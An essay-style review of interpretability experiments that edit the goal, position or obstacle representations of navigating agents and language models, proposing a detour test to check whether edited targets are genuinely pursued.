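Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that has a single goal and never receives a reward. Like the agents that Swaminathan and colleagues trained, it learns from its own movements to represent each place s by a list of numbers ψ(s). The similarity between a place and the goal g is

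ψ(s)ᵀψ(g)

which is 1 if the two lists are identical. Bastankhah and colleagues proved, under an assumption about what training achieves, that the agent in effect tries to collect as much similarity as it can. The value of an action is the expected sum

ψ(s₀)ᵀψ(g) + γψ(s₁)ᵀψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)ᵀψ(g) + …

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the places the agent passes through. The factor γ, which was 0.99, makes later places count slightly less.

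To test this, they moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal at several stages of training. The agent went to the nearest region of high similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. An observer who knew only the goal's position might have mistaken the agent's movement away from it for a planned detour, when the agent was heading for that region.

They then altered the representations themselves in Four Rooms, a square maze of four connected rooms. When they gave a patch of the top-right room the same representation as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often than in a control run. It often went to the patch even on runs when it also reached the real goal. In another experiment, they gave every place in one room the negative of the goal's representation. The agent avoided that room and found another way to the goal.

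The patch is close to an edited target, but it may not strictly be the result of an activation edit. In this version of the algorithm, a separate network chooses the actions and learns from the similarities during training, so the altered patch probably affected the agent's behaviour through further training.

The experiments also weren't designed to require steps away from the goal. In another of their Four Rooms experiments, the agent started in one corner and the goal was in the opposite corner. It could go through either of the other two rooms and get closer to the goal with every step. Making one room unattractive left the other route open, so the agent could avoid that room without moving away from the goal.

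A better test would start the agent directly across a wall from the patch, with the only gap behind the agent. The agent would pass if it reached the patch about as often as it reaches a real goal in the same position. Training would have to stop before the test because, until the agent finds its goal, training lowers the similarity of places it has visited without success. If training continued, a pocket in the wall would gradually become less attractive and the agent would leave it, much as Hull's animals give up the direct path. Even when Bastankhah and colleagues used an imaginary goal that matched no place in the maze, the agent eventually explored the whole maze.

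This agent may be attracted to places whose representations are similar to the goal's, instead of places physically close to it. This is clearest in a simplified version without neural networks, which tends to choose whichever neighbouring place is most similar to the goal. This rule is local attraction with similarity in place of straight-line distance, and it can trap an agent in the same way. When Bastankhah and colleagues trained the simplified agent with randomly chosen goals, it often got stuck in small regions where similarity had stayed slightly higher.

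Maximizing the sum of future similarities can lead to a different choice from looking one step ahead. Suppose similarity is 0.5 everywhere in a pocket, 0 along the detour and 1 at a target 13 steps away. An agent that looks one step ahead stays in the pocket. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever gives a sum of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, while going to the target and staying there gives about 0.99¹³ / 0.01 ≈ 88. An agent that estimated these sums correctly would leave.

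An edited patch might also be harder to reach than a real goal because changing its representation doesn't create a trail to it. Once the agent has found its real goal, training raises the similarity of places along the successful route, leaving a trail that the agent can follow next time. An agent that relied on this trail might find its way round a wall to the real goal but not to the patch.

### A compass that points at the goal

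A more recent edit changes the direction in which a network represents its goal. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined TaxiGPT in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). TaxiGPT is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on random drives through Manhattan. It receives the taxi's origin, destination and previous moves, and predicts the next move.

They found what they call a "goal compass" in its activations, a plane in which the angle of the activations indicates the straight-line direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of moves remained legal.

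They also set the compass to a chosen direction at each move, for up to 12 moves. Across 16 directions, the taxi's overall course differed from the chosen one by a median of 18.1 degrees. The streets would have allowed a median error of only one degree, so the taxi followed the compass roughly.

This edit makes the taxi go in one direction, such as north, wherever it is. The researchers produced this directional drift on purpose. The edit doesn't give the taxi a target, so no step can count as leading away from one. To turn it into a target edit, they could choose an intersection and recalculate the direction to it after every move. The taxi would pass the detour test if it could reach an intersection when the only open route there began by leading away from it.

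The edited compass would probably fail this test if nothing else helped the taxi. The compass ignores the streets. The separate mechanism that favours legal moves would stop the taxi from driving through a building but wouldn't detect a dead end ahead, so the two together provide only local attraction restricted to legal moves.

However, the taxi might escape a dead end by wandering. TaxiGPT learned from random drives, and its successful routes were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest ones. Beckmann and colleagues found another direction in its activations that controls how much it wanders. With one setting, successful routes were only 1.26 times as long as the shortest, but the share of rides that reached the goal fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. Some of the lost rides may have got stuck where the original model would have wandered out, though the edit may also have disturbed the network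 in other ways. A detour test should use both the wandering and the direct setting, because a taxi that succeeds only when it wanders gives little evidence that it is pursuing the goal.

TaxiGPT has already faced a "detour test", but without an edited target. At each move, the experimenters had a 75% chance of overriding the model and forcing its least likely legal move, which almost always led away from the goal. They stopped overriding it once the taxi had just enough moves left to reach the goal. The model succeeded on 63.1% of rides. Because the experimenters forced the detours, this result shows how well the model recovers from them, but not whether it would choose them.

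The failures still matter for a real detour test. Beckmann and colleagues traced many of them to a weakened signal for the taxi's current position, especially when the taxi had driven a long way and was still far from its goal. Strengthening the correct position signal after each move raised the success rate to 71.9%. An agent with an edited target might likewise fail a long detour because it loses track of where it is, so the real-target control needs a route of the same length.

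Their method also suggests a version of the test that changes the agent's encoded position instead of the goal. In 200 scenes, they changed the position from one intersection next to the goal to another where the correct move was different. The model then made the correct move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used randomly chosen intersections. Each correct move led directly to the goal. Researchers could instead choose a position from which the correct first move leads away from the goal.

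Other target edits don't yet work well enough without an obstacle to justify adding one. *ManipScope* (2026) describes an attempt to redirect a robot by replacing some of its internal representations with ones from a run with a different instruction. The robot's commanded movements changed, but the average shift in favour of the other target was only 0.56 millimetres, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.30.

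Trying the test on a system known to plan would also be useful. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) describes one that predicts a map and scores each move by the remaining path cost. In one example, two wall squares separated it from a goal in the same row. Its first move increased the straight-line distance to the goal from 4 to √17, or about 4.12, but opened a route round the wall. If this planner failed a similar detour after researchers edited its goal, they would have reason to suspect the edit or the test.

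### Passages switched on and off

Spies, Edwards and colleagues edited the obstacle instead of the target in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024). Their transformers received a maze as a list of connections between squares, followed by a start and a target, then output the path. The two models they studied solved about 95% of mazes.

They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into simpler features, to find features for individual connections in the maze. They could then switch a connection on or off inside the network without changing the text of the maze. The route changed sensibly in at least some cases. In one example, they switched on a connection that wasn't in the maze, and the model wrote the path that would have been correct if it had been there.

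Switching connections on worked better than switching them off. One of the two models, nicknamed Stan, responded correctly to 35% of the added connections and to none of the removals. But the removals were not a fair test for Stan. The mazes had no loops, so removing a connection would normally cut a maze in two. The researchers therefore had to start with a maze that had an extra connection for the edit to remove, and Stan couldn't solve mazes with more connections than it had seen in training.

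Removals are more useful than additions for a detour test, because switching off a connection can force the model to take more steps away from the target, while switching on a shortcut leads to fewer. Unfortunately, Spies and colleagues got weaker results for removals, though this may only mean that connections are hard to erase. They also did not sort their results by the number of steps away from the target.

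Later work supports the idea that transformers can represent which places connect. In TaxiGPT, Beckmann and colleagues injected the feature for an intersection and then supplied a move. For 76.6% of streets, the feature for the correct next intersection grew the most. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites the maze study as evidence that transformers build causal models of mazes. None of this shows what would happen if the target were edited too.

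To test this, researchers could replace the model's representation of the target square with that of another square whose route begins with steps leading away from it. The model would pass if it wrote a legal path to the new square about as often as it does when the text names that square as the target. *Policy Gradient Steering* also leaves this untested, because it changes which of two routes an agent prefers without moving the goal.

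### Planned words and edited states

A language model writing verse can also have a destination, the rhyme word at the end of a line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, often has features active for a possible rhyme word before it starts the line. In 2025, researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It also changed the earlier words to lead up to the new ending. This was not a detour, because nothing required the model to move away from that ending first. A detour test would require the line to begin with a phrase that made the injected word less likely. The model would pass if it used the phrase and still worked its way to the word. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that similar edits work in 23 open-weight models. However, Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that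 only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information at the end of the previous line about the coming rhyme. An edit at that point can therefore change a model's destination even if the model doesn't normally store it there.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) separated these possibilities more clearly in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained language models to apply a series of operations to a state and write down each result. They then edited the model's internal record of one state and left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next operation to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edit but changed the next operation, the answer changed to match. The equivalent for a navigating agent would be the version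 of Tolman's test described earlier, in which the edited target stays where it is and the barrier moves.

Shih and colleagues also found that edits can succeed without reproducing the model's natural state. Effective edits were 26 times as large as the natural change in activations in one word task and 77 times as large in another. Copying the natural activations at a single layer produced less than 2% of the effect of copying them at all the remaining layers. An edit that moves an agent across an open floor may therefore leave its network in a very different state from the one a real target would produce.

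### A language model among walls

GPT-OSS-20B would be a good candidate for a full test, because Arghal and colleagues measured how well it gets around walls and decoded maps from its activations. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on 7 × 7 grids, but 78.7% were on 15 × 15 grids. Walls also made its task harder. In the table, a density of 0 means an open floor and 1 means a maze without loops. The last column gives the share of wrong moves that would have been optimal on the decoded map.

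| Wall density | Optimal moves | Wrong moves explained by the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 37.4% |

The decoded maps could help explain failures on a detour. If the model walks into a dead end and the map decoded at that moment shows no wall there, the model may be pursuing the target using an inaccurate map. If the map does show the wall, local attraction is a more plausible explanation.

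However, this evidence would be weak in dense mazes. A map that pointed to one of the four moves at random would explain about 25% of the wrong moves, which isn't far below 37.4%. The probes also recovered walls less reliably than the goal. Across all grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with 86.9% on the real grids, so the maps evidently miss some of what the model uses.

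Objects that resemble goals could also interfere with the test. The model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. When one of two equally short routes contained a key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. But when it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Its instructions included an example in which the key was beyond the door, so the agent had to walk past the door and come back. So the model can postpone a direct approach when its instructions explain why it should, but these runs used a real goal.

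Arghal and colleagues edited the target when they copied activations from another grid, but this worked only when they copied all layers at once. They chose pairs of grids with different optimal moves. However, they scored only the next move, on 7 × 7 grids, and didn't require that move to lead away from the goal.

Even if these edits had faced a detour, copying another run's activations at every layer would have been too strong an edit to be informative. Copying them where the prompt describes the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. Copying them just before the answer transfers the other run's decision, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that it should step away from the target. The best edit would use the smallest set of layers that redirects the model on an open floor, and would leave out the activations immediately before the answer.

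The three-square corridor with the target beyond its closed end would fit on a 9 × 9 grid. On grids of that size, 95.2% of the model's moves were optimal. If its errors were independent, it would complete the 11-step route without a mistake in about 58% of runs with a real target. That rate is high enough for a failure caused by the edit to be detectable. The edited model would pass if it left the corridor and reached the edited target about as often as it reached the real one. The model also writes out its reasoning before each move, so researchers could check whether it still referred to the goal's original coordinates.
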